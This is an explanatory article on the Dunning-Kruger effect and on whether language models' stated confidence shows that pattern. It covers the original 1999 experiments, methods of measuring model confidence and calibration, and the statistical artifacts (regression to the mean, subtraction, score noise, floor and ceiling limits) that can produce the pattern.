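# Dunning-Kruger patterns in language models' self-assessment, and the statistical artifacts that can produce them

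## The Dunning-Kruger effect and how a language model's self-assessment is measured

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate their own performance, and to overrate it by more than people who do well. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999 after a series of experiments on university students. Researchers have since argued over how much of the effect is psychological and how much is a statistical artifact. More recently, several teams have reported the same pattern in large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If they are right, a model's expressions of confidence are least reliable on the tasks it does badly, where users most need a warning.

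### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates in four studies. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other three tests had right answers: 20 logic questions from a law-school admissions guide (45 students), 20 questions on English grammar (84 students), and ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule (140 students). Afterwards, the students placed themselves among their peers on a percentile scale, where 50 means exactly average. In the last three studies, they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

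Kruger and Dunning sorted the students by test score, divided them into quarters, and plotted each quarter's average actual percentile alongside its average self-estimate. The line for actual percentiles necessarily rises steeply, because the students were sorted by score, while the line for self-estimates rises far less. Across the four studies, the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed itself around the 62nd. The lines cross toward the right of the plot, where the top quarter placed itself too low.

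| Test | Group | Real percentile | Self-placement | Real score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 questions) | Bottom quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | Bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (10 questions) | Bottom quarter | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top quarter | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

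On each of these tests, the top quarter placed itself higher than the bottom quarter did, so the original numbers don't support the popular claim that the ignorant are more confident than the experts. Self-ratings rose with skill, but by much less than actual performance did. On the grammar test, the two groups were 79 percentile points apart in performance but only nine apart in self-placement. The one exception is the number of correct answers students guessed they had on the logic test, which was 14.2 for the bottom quarter and 14.0 for the top. With 11 students in one group and 13 in the other, that result is better read as a tie than as a reversal.

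Kruger and Dunning explained the bottom quarter's error by a "dual burden". The knowledge that lets someone write a grammatical sentence is the same knowledge that lets them recognise one, so a person who lacks it makes mistakes and also can't see them. (They explained the top quarter's modesty differently: good students judged their own work fairly well but assumed that everyone else had done well too.)

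Two further experiments bear on this account. Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study back to grade five other students' tests. The bottom quarter's grades tracked the real scores less closely, with an average correlation of 0.37 against the top quarter's 0.66, and seeing better work did not lead these students to lower their opinion of their own work. In the card-puzzle study, half the students received a short lesson in the logic of the puzzles. Bottom-quarter students who took the lesson lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0 out of ten, while those who did not raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. This result is the paper's best evidence for the dual burden, though the puzzle is a favourable case. The bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles, so a student who learned the rule could see at once that nearly every earlier answer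 was wrong.

Kruger and Dunning also limited their account to tasks where knowing how to do something and doing it are nearly the same thing, as in logic or grammar. Golf is different, because even a bad golfer can see the ball go astray. People also need enough knowledge to come up with an answer that looks right to them, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. The usual tests for language models, factual questions and programming, seem to fall well within these limits.

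In an interview with Nautilus, Dunning said that chatbots do show the effect, with some exceptions. He mentioned a game in which people invent a phrase, ask a chatbot what it means, and get a definition back. That is evidence that chatbots answer when they should hold back, but it isn't yet evidence of the 1999 pattern, which requires that weaker chatbots, or chatbots facing harder questions, misjudge themselves more.

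### Obtaining a confidence from a model

A student can fill in a questionnaire. With a model, researchers have several options, and the choice can change the answer.

The simplest way to measure a model's self-assessment is to ask how confident it is. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, requested a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1 in the same reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own finished answer, then requests a score from 0 to 100. The confidence stated under either method tends to be coarse. When Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models of the GPT-4 generation, most of the numbers fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. This rounding has since become less common, but only in some models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in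 *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found multiples of five in 91% of the estimates from ordinary chat models on one task and in 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whom the answer is attributed to. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the same answer attributed to the user. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was the model's own.

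Researchers can instead ask for a forecast before the model attempts the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and ran the tasks separately. They had to set the newer models' hidden reasoning to zero, because otherwise a model could solve the task before giving its forecast. A forecast is about the question rather than a particular answer, and can rest on different information from a confidence given afterwards. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but noted that such a model may have learned only how hard questions are in general. They tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data,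 and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

A third measure of confidence comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) as it produces text. Researchers with access to these probabilities can read them without asking the model how confident it is. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the confidence in option B. For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. Large models that had not yet been trained for chat did well by these measures. For models tuned on human feedback to act as assistants, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence the model stated as a number was usually closer to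 its actual accuracy than the token probability was.

That comparison is less reliable than it looks. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and varied only the text before it when measuring its token probability. Across 20 pairings of model and dataset, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Judged by these scores, the models underrated themselves in 18 of the 20 pairings after the bare question, but overrated themselves in all 20 after the original prompt. A researcher could therefore find either overestimation or underestimation in the same answers, depending on the text before them.

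The last method asks models to compare questions instead of rating their confidence on a scale. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, noted that GPT-4 had given the same confidence, 0.9, to half the questions across 12 datasets, which makes those questions hard to tell apart. So they showed models two questions with their answers and asked which one the model was more confident it had answered correctly. After many such comparisons, they scored the questions with the Elo system used in chess. A question gains points when the model picks it, and gains more when the existing scores made that pick unlikely. The scores give a fine-grained ranking but don't show how confident the model is overall, because a model that was nearly certain of every answer and one that doubted every answer could make identical choices. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger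 Effect?* (2025), a study of programming questions, rescales such scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts accuracy from them, but the difference is hard to interpret.

### Overestimation, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Write $c_i$ for its confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the average of the $y_i$, and overestimation is average confidence minus accuracy:

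$$\text{overestimation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Overestimation is stated confidence minus accuracy, here nine percentage points, and a negative value means underestimation. A Dunning-Kruger pattern is then overestimation that grows as accuracy falls, whatever the cause.

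The 1999 paper became famous for a different quantity, people's ratings of their own percentile rank. Michael and colleagues, following earlier work in psychology, distinguish overestimation of one's own performance from *overplacement*, an exaggerated belief that one is better than others. The percentile ratings measure overplacement. The closest human counterpart to a model's overestimation is the error in people's guesses at their raw scores. For the bottom quarter on the grammar test, that error was 3.7 questions out of 20, or about 18 percentage points, compared with an error of 51 points in percentile rank.

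Overestimation can hide errors that cancel out. If a model is far too sure of half its answers and far too doubtful of the rest, the average may look perfect. Calibration is the stricter standard: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

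$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

A perfect ECE is zero. Because ECE uses the absolute difference in each bin, overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another, so ECE is never smaller than the size of the overestimation. For the same reason, ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. ECE also depends somewhat on how answers are binned, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in ten bins, while Michael and colleagues used ten equal ranges of confidence plus an extra bin for answers given with complete certainty.

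Neither measure shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers call that ability discrimination and usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because only the order matters, adding 20 points to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

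Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 60% confidence each time. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its overestimation and ECE are both zero. But its stated confidence can't help identify the four errors, because it is the same for every answer. All 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. If the model had instead stated 95% on the six right answers and 75% on the four wrong ones, AUROC would be 1, but average confidence would be 87%, 27 points above accuracy.

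| Confidence stated | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overestimation | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten answers | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 75% when wrong | 60% | 87% | 27 points | 0.33 | 1 |

The second set of numbers is badly inflated, but a user who discarded every answer below 90% would be left with no errors.

Something like the second row happens in practice. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After the team removed faulty entries and problems that already had solutions, 87 remained. The average forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine problems, a rate of 0.103. ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the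 difference between those two figures, because the model was too confident in every bin. AUROC was nonetheless 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 problems with forecasts below 60% and three of the eight with forecasts in the eighties. The forecasts were therefore very poor as probabilities but had some value as a ranking, though the AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes and some of them shared a method of proof.

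The distinction matters because the dual-burden account is about discrimination. It holds that poor performers can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. The quartile plot shows only the level of self-assessment, which a group can get wrong even if its members can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Kruger and Dunning seem to have recognized the need for a separate test, because in the card-puzzle study they had students mark each of their own answers as right or wrong. Untrained students from the bottom quarter correctly marked 3.5 out of ten.

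### Weaker models, or weaker subjects?

The claim that language models show a Dunning-Kruger effect can mean two things. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, which tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, distinguishes between them.

The between-model claim is that weaker models overestimate themselves more than stronger ones do. Each model is treated like one student in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 work, and its accuracy and average confidence over all the questions are plotted as one point. This is the closer parallel to the 1999 work, but the samples are tiny. Kruger and Dunning had at least 45 participants in every study, while the programming study had six models and Michael and colleagues had 11, from five companies. To get more, the programming study also counted one model under different personas, repeated random samples from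 one model, and ten rewordings of a prompt as separate participants. Such variants share a single set of learned parameters, so differences between their scores probably come more from wording and chance than from skill.

The within-model claim is that a model overestimates itself more in the subjects where it performs worse, for instance more in COBOL, an old and now rare programming language, than in Python. The plot then shows one model's subjects in place of the students. Psychologists have long known a similar pattern, the hard-easy effect, in which people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and overestimate it less, or underestimate it, on easy ones. Kruger and Dunning considered this closely related to their own effect. They thought a task can be hard by nature or because the person lacks skill, and that both lead to much overconfidence.

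Still, either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of Python questions and 70% of COBOL questions right, a weak one gets 60% and 40%, and there are equal numbers of questions in each language. If the strong model always states 80% and the weak one always states 50%, neither overestimates its overall accuracy, so the between-model claim fails, but both overestimate their accuracy by ten points in COBOL and underestimate it by ten points in Python. If instead the strong model states five points more than its accuracy in each language and the weak one states 30 points more, the weak model overestimates itself far more, but each model's error is the same in both languages.

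## How the pattern can arise without any failure of self-knowledge

Suppose four language models take the same test and get 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the answers right, and each states 90% confidence in every answer. They overestimate their accuracy by 60, 40, 20 and 0 percentage points, so the correlation between overestimation and accuracy is −1. The weakest model looks very overconfident and the strongest looks perfectly calibrated, but all four state the same confidence, which carries no information about their performance. The strongest model's confidence matches its accuracy only by coincidence.

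A Dunning-Kruger pattern can appear when weak and strong performers are equally poor at judging their own skill. It can also appear when everyone judges their skill perfectly, if the test is short enough.

### Subtraction

The four models are an extreme case of a general rule. Write $A$ for accuracy and $C$ for average stated confidence, and let $\beta$ be the confidence slope, the number of points by which $C$ changes when $A$ changes by one point. In an ordinary least-squares fit, $\beta$ is the covariance of $C$ and $A$ divided by the variance of $A$. The slope of overestimation on accuracy is then

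$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(C-A,\,A)}{\operatorname{var}(A)} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{cov}(C,\,A)}{\operatorname{var}(A)} - 1 \;=\; \beta - 1$$

Overestimation shrinks as accuracy rises whenever $\beta$, the slope of self-assessed accuracy on actual accuracy, is below 1. If $\beta$ is exactly 1, overestimation does not change with accuracy, however overconfident everyone is. If $\beta$ is above 1, overestimation grows with accuracy. This arithmetic applies to any two columns of numbers, whether they come from students, models or dice.

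| Stated confidence at accuracies of 30, 50, 70 and 90% | Confidence slope | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 | 60, 40, 20, 0 |
| 80, 82, 84, 86 | 0.1 | 50, 32, 14, −4 |
| 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

In the second row, confidence and accuracy have a correlation of exactly 1. Anyone who ranked the four models by their stated confidence would get the order right, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern is still nearly as strong as in the first row. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, warn against confusing an imperfect correlation with a slope below 1. The two are linked by

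$$\beta = r\,\frac{s_C}{s_A}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $s_C$ and $s_A$ are the standard deviations of confidence and accuracy. The slope can be low because confidence is a poor guide to who did well, or because confidence varies too little, or both.

Language models are especially prone to the second problem. The models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%. If every model in a group stays within that range while accuracy runs from 30% for the weakest to 90% for the strongest, their confidence can rise by at most 20 points, one third of the 60-point rise in accuracy.

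The pattern can arise without weak performers being more confident than strong ones. If they were, the slope of confidence against performance would be negative, as in the popular internet drawing where confidence rises quickly to "Mount Stupid" and then drops sharply as people learn more. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala point out in the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* that the drawing isn't based on real data.

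Kruger and Dunning's logic test comes close to the constant-confidence case. The bottom and top quarters both guessed that they had scored about 14 out of 20, so the slope between them was about zero. Writing for Social Science Space, the mathematician Eric Gaze called this "not a terrible self-assessment by either group". A guess of 14 would be reasonable for a student who knew roughly what students usually score but had no idea how the test had gone.

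The pattern also depends on the scale. On the grammar test, the slope of self-ratings against performance between the bottom and top quarters was 0.56 in numbers of right answers but only 0.11 in percentiles. Part of the difference arises because students judging their percentile also have to judge everyone else. Another part arises because percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 by construction. This turned a gap of 36 percentage points in test scores into one of 79 points in rank, but the students' self-ratings didn't spread out to match.

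### Luck in the test score

In the cases so far, weak and strong performers both had a real defect, since their confidence did not follow their performance. Luck can produce the same pattern even when self-assessment has no defect.

Take a large class in which every student has the same true skill, a 60% chance of getting any question right. Each student knows this and says "60%". The class sits a 20-question test. The standard deviation of the scores is

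$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, all of it luck. Now sort the students by score and cut the class into quarters, as Kruger and Dunning did. The bottom quarter scores about 46% on average and the top quarter about 74%, and everyone has said 60%. The plot shows the unlucky overestimating themselves by 14 points and the lucky underestimating themselves by 14.

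McIntosh and Della Sala attribute this to double-dipping, the use of one test score both to sort people by skill and to check their self-assessments. Bad luck that puts a student in the bottom quarter also makes that student's estimate look too high. If the class took a second test, the original bottom quarter would average 60%. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Francis Galton described the effect in the 1880s after comparing the heights of parents and their children.

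Real students and real models do differ in skill, so luck is only part of the spread in their scores. If everyone states their true skill exactly, the confidence slope equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill:

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\text{skill})}{\operatorname{var}(\text{skill}) + \operatorname{var}(\text{luck})}$$

Psychologists call this ratio the test's reliability. Suppose skill varies around 60% with a standard deviation of ten points. On a 20-question test, the ratio is a little under one half, so people who know their own skill perfectly would seem to track only about half of the differences in performance. On a 1,500-question test, it is about 0.98. In the class where everyone has the same skill, using 1,500 questions instead of 20 cuts the errors of the top and bottom quarters from 14 points to under two.

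This is why the objection is stronger against the 1999 experiments than against most work on language models. The 1999 tests had at most 30 items. On the 20 logic questions, luck alone could have put about 27 points between the top and bottom quarters, and the actual gap was 37. The 27 is a rough upper figure because it treats all the questions as equally hard. Even so, luck can't fully explain the 1999 results. On these figures, if students had known their true skill, the slope of their guesses against their scores would have been nearly one half, but it was about zero.

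By contrast, on the 1,140 programming tasks that Barkan and colleagues used, chance variation in a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 1.5 percentage points, while models often differ by ten or twenty. For a large benchmark, then, noise in the score is a weak objection, much weaker than the objection that confidence barely changes. Noise matters more when researchers divide a benchmark into small pieces. If they split 1,500 questions evenly among 50 subjects, each subject has 30, and the subject scores of a model that is right 60% of the time will vary by chance with a standard deviation of nine points.

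Whether luck excuses a wrong estimate depends on what the test-taker was asked to estimate. In Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out that a student who got 60% of the answers right did get 60% right. The score may be a shaky measure of ability, but it is an exact record of the result, which researchers often ask students to estimate. Students may also be able to notice their luck. A student who knows six topics in ten perfectly, and nothing about the rest, will notice when the unfamiliar ones come up and should lower the estimate accordingly. A model that gives a separate confidence for each answer can do the same. Luck fully excuses a wrong estimate only when the test-taker is unsure of every answer.

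### Regression plus a general bias

In the example, the top and bottom quarters err by equal amounts in opposite directions, but when Kruger and Dunning's students ranked themselves among their peers, the bottom quarter erred by far more than the top. Any statistical explanation has to account for this difference.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, supplied one. (This Krueger has an extra "e" and was on the other side of the argument.) They combined regression with a second well-known fact, that people in general rate themselves above average. Magnus and Peresetsky cite two surveys of the sort: 42% of engineers at a company put their own work in the top 5%, and 94% of college professors thought they performed above average. In symbols, the proposal is

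$$\text{self-placement} = 50 + \text{bias} + \beta \times (\text{real percentile} - 50)$$

with the same bias and the same slope for everyone. A slope below 1 makes the low scorers err upward and the high scorers err downward. The bias then lifts everybody, which adds to the first error and cancels part of the second.

The equation fits the published averages well. With a bias of 15.5 points and a slope of 0.1, it gives self-placements on the logic test of 61.7 for the bottom quarter and 69.1 for the top, where the students said 62 and 68. On the grammar test it gives 61.5 and 69.4, where they said 61 and 70. Fitting the card puzzles takes a steeper slope, about a third, but the same bias. So a student at the 12th percentile and one at the 86th could be equally bad at judging themselves and equally biased in their own favor, and the first would still be wrong by 50 points and the second by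 17.

Krueger and Mueller ran a replication to test whether poor insight also causes poor performers to overrate themselves. If it does, measures of insight should account statistically for the link between low scores and large errors. They tried several measures and none did, though this null result is only as good as the measures they chose. When they removed either the regression or the general bias from the data, the errors of high and low scorers were no longer lopsided. This counts against a separate defect in the lowest scorers, which should have made their errors larger than the shared slope and bias predict. High scorers did worse in one respect, as they were more likely to ignore their own estimates of how the others had done when placing themselves within the group.

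Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal. They accepted that an unreliable test contributes to the pattern, but denied that unreliability could "fully explain" it. In later work with colleagues, they estimated how unreliable their tests were and corrected for it, which made little difference.

Schimmack thinks the reply addressed only half of Krueger and Mueller's criticism. A correction for unreliability deals with their argument about luck in the scores, but not with their argument about subtracting scores from guesses to measure overestimation. If the logic students took a perfectly reliable test and all still guessed 14, the worst would still overestimate themselves the most. Schimmack also calls the pattern a statistical necessity, which is slightly too strong, since a slope of 1 or more is arithmetically possible when guesses are plotted against raw scores. In practice it is close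 to a necessity, because nobody expects people's guesses both to vary as widely as their results and to match them.

Dunning also answered this version of the argument, in a 2011 review that Schimmack quotes. He said that calling the pattern regression is "merely relabeling" it, because someone still has to explain why perceived and real performance are so loosely connected. He is right that a slope of 0.1 needs an explanation. But ordinary uncertainty about how the test went would be enough to explain it, and that uncertainty can be the same for the best and worst performers. Kruger and Dunning had proposed a more specific explanation, that a lack of insight comes with a lack of skill.

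### Random numbers and the "autocorrelation" argument

The subtraction argument can also be made with simulated data. In 2002 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman and two colleagues generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19, the first number standing for real knowledge and the second for self-reported knowledge. They sorted the pairs into quarters by the first number. In the results, which Schimmack reproduces, the bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean on "knowledge" but only 0.21 below on "self-report", while the top quarter averaged 1.36 above and 0.27 above. A researcher who mistook these numbers for test results would have reported highly significant overestimation in the bottom quarter and underestimation in the top quarter.

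Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016), in *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, used simulations like this to compare ways of graphing self-assessment data. They advised against plotting self-assessment error against score, for individuals or group averages, and against the line charts by quartile that Kruger and Dunning made famous. They preferred a scatterplot of self-assessment against score, with one dot per person and a fitted line. This shows the slope directly, so readers are less likely to mistake a flat line for a finding about the lowest scorers. They also recommended averaging over participants and plotting one dot per question, which reduces the noise in individual answers.

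*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (Blair Fix, Economics from the Top Down, 2022) is the best-known popular statement of the argument. Fix imagines a psychologist who tests 1,000 people, unaware that the data curator has lost the results and replaced them with random numbers. The psychologist finds no relation between the scores, $x$, and the self-assessments, $y$, but plotting the error, $y - x$, against $x$ shows a strong downward trend. When the data are charted by quarter, the effect is larger than in the 1999 paper. By "autocorrelation" Fix means that $x$ appears on both axes, so the analyst is partly correlating a variable with itself. (Statisticians usually keep the word for a series that correlates with its own past values.) Fix concludes that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology".

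If scores $x$ and self-ratings $y$ are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between $y - x$ and $x$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. If both are also uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the four quarters, grouped by score, have average scores of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, and the average self-rating in each is 50.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because it treats a correlation of zero between $y$ and $x$ as the baseline for people with sound self-knowledge. Fix's random numbers describe a thousand people who have no idea how they did. The worst of them overrate themselves by 37.5 points on average, and their self-assessments would mislead anyone who relied on them. If people knew their own scores, the slope of $y$ on $x$ would be 1 and the trend in $y - x$ would vanish, even though $x$ would still appear in both variables. Asking whether $y - x$ falls with $x$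 is the same as asking whether that slope is below 1, which is a sensible question as long as luck plays little part in the score.

Fix and the defenders of the effect partly mean different things by it. Fix sees no Dunning-Kruger effect in a scatterplot of random numbers because people of all abilities are "equally terrible" at judging themselves. That is correct if the effect means that the unskilled are *worse judges* of themselves than the skilled. But the effect can also mean that the unskilled overestimate themselves more, and random numbers show that pattern strongly.

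A similar confusion affects an argument that Jonathan Jarry reported in an article for McGill University (2021). Patrick McKnight, a psychologist at George Mason University, repeated the simulations and noticed that the pattern became clearer as the measurement error grew. McKnight argued that the effect can't be real, because real findings get weaker when researchers add error. But error in a self-assessment may come from a flawed questionnaire or from the person not knowing the answer. In the second case, more error means less self-knowledge, so a measure of poor self-knowledge should rise. A simulation that adds random noise doesn't distinguish between these two sources of error.

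The statistician Andrew Gelman (2021), in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?*, recommends reversing the graph's axes to plot actual results against predicted ones, which is the usual advice for judging predictions. Plotting predicted results against actual ones will give a slope below 1 even for good predictions, because of natural variation.

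A Dunning-Kruger pattern can appear even when people estimate their scores as well as their information allows. Suppose skill varies around an average of 60% with a standard deviation of ten points, on a test so long that luck hardly matters. Each person has a rough impression of their own performance, with an error that also has a standard deviation of ten points. Because the real variation and the error are equally large, the best estimate lies halfway between the impression and the average. People who score 40% will then estimate 50% on average, and people who score 80% will estimate 70%, which is a Dunning-Kruger pattern with a slope of one half. Yet the estimates are perfectly calibrated, because people who estimate 70% score 70% on average, and the same holds at every other level.

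The pattern can also arise within a single language model. Suppose the model's confidence is calibrated but reflects only part of what makes a question difficult. If a researcher sorts subjects by the model's accuracy, the model will tend to be overconfident in the subjects where it is least accurate and underconfident in those where it is most accurate.

Grouping people by self-rating instead of by score doesn't settle everything either. With Fix's random numbers, people who rate themselves at 12.5 score 50 on average, so people with low self-ratings underestimate themselves and people with high self-ratings overestimate themselves. This is a different fact from the original pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves, but both are true of the same people.

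*How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017) reports data from people as well as simulations. In the study, 1,154 participants took a 25-question test of how well they understood science as a way of knowing, and rated how well they could meet each of the 25 challenges. The usual crossed lines appeared when the results were charted by quarter of test scores. The team then grouped participants by academic rank, which doesn't depend on the luck of one test, and found that first- and second-year undergraduates overestimated themselves by 2.1 percentage points on average, while professors underestimated themselves by 2.4. Only 5.3% of all participants overestimated themselves by more than 30 points, and the team thought these people might deserve the label "unskilled and unaware of it".

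These numbers are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that beginners are hugely overconfident, but they are weaker evidence about the least able. Eleven per cent of the junior undergraduates landed in the top quarter, so their average mixes good students with bad. And if the 5.3% of participants all belonged to the bottom quarter, they would make up about a fifth of it. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, a reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, Dunning (2022) complains that Nuhfer's team collected fine-grained ratings and then threw away much of the detail by grouping people into crude categories. The complaint has some merit, but the averages by academic rank don't depend on those categories.

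Guessing is another source of the pattern. Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, gathered 11,229 scores on the same science test, each with a self-rating given afterwards, and simulated another 11,229 participants who answered at random. They estimate that at least 90% of the real participants took the exercise seriously and rated themselves imperfectly but reasonably well, with over- and underestimation about equally common. Random guessers could account for nearly all of the gross overestimates, because random answers on a test with four options per question score around 25%, while random self-ratings average around 50%. However, the simulation shows only that bored participants could produce the extreme cases, since an earnest student who knew nothing, guessed throughout and rated themselves optimistically would leave the same record.

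### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy and confidence both stop at 0% and 100%. A model with accuracy $A$ can therefore overestimate itself by at most $1 - A$ and underestimate itself by at most $A$:

$$-A \;\le\; C - A \;\le\; 1 - A$$

A model that answers 30% of questions correctly can overestimate its accuracy by up to 70 points but underestimate it by at most 30. At 90% accuracy, it can overestimate by at most 10 points but underestimate by up to 90. An accurate estimate is still possible at either level, but if estimates contain random error, these limits tend to produce overestimates when accuracy is low and underestimates when it is high.

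The economists Marian Krajc and Andreas Ortmann pointed out in 2008 that a student in Kruger and Dunning's bottom quarter who guesses the wrong quarter can only guess too high, while a student in the top quarter can only guess too low. Magnus and Peresetsky built a full explanation on the same idea. They give the example of a brilliant student who usually scores 95 or 99 out of 100 but predicts 85 or 90, because there is hardly any room to predict higher and plenty to predict lower.

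Magnus and Peresetsky used data from 665 second-year students at an economics college in Moscow, collected from 2016 to 2019. The students took a statistics exam in two 80-minute halves, each worth 50 points. At the end of the first half, they predicted their grade for the whole exam, and a prediction within three points of the actual grade earned a bonus point. The average prediction, 38.6, was very close to the average grade, 39.8. Magnus and Peresetsky removed the average error for each year's class, then examined whether the remaining errors depended on the grade.

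They assumed that they did not. In their model, a student with grade $x$ has in mind a prediction

$$y^* = x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the same for good and bad students. The student then writes down $y^*$ if it lies between 0 and 100, writes 0 if it is lower and 100 if it is higher. Economists call this a tobit model, after James Tobin, who introduced it in 1958 for data that pile up at a limit. With $a = -x/\sigma$ and $b = (100-x)/\sigma$, the average prediction of students whose grade is $x$ works out as

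$$h(x) = 100\,[1-\Phi(b)] + x\,[\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)] + \sigma\,[\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)]$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The first term covers students whose estimates are lowered to 100, and the other two cover students who write down the estimate they had in mind. Students whose estimates are raised to 0 add nothing.

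Without the limits, $h(x)$ would equal $x$ and there would be no pattern. With them, the size of the pattern depends heavily on $\sigma$.

| Real grade | Average prediction if $\sigma$ = 12.5 | Average prediction if $\sigma$ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| 80 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| 90 | 88.5 | 82.4 |

Magnus and Peresetsky estimated $\sigma$ from the individual predictions by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable, and got 12.5. At that value the limits have little effect, especially near a grade of 40, where the average student was.

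No student predicts exactly 0 or 100, however, so Magnus and Peresetsky tried a second version with soft limits. In this version, a student whose $y^*$ falls below 0 writes a random number somewhat above 0, and one whose $y^*$ exceeds 100 writes a random number somewhat below 100. This strengthens the pattern at both ends. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\sigma$ stayed almost the same, at 12.7. The resulting curve followed the students' actual averages closely at low grades but not at high ones, which Magnus and Peresetsky attribute to scarce data, as only 14% of the grades were above 60.

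They then fitted the model differently, by choosing whatever values brought its curve closest to a smoothed curve through the data. The fit was nearly perfect, and they concluded from it that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artifact and needs no psychological explanation. But the fit depends on a $\sigma$ of 29.6, which is more than twice the actual standard deviation of 13 for the differences between raw predictions and grades. If students' predictions had scattered that widely, they would often have missed their grade by 30 points or more.

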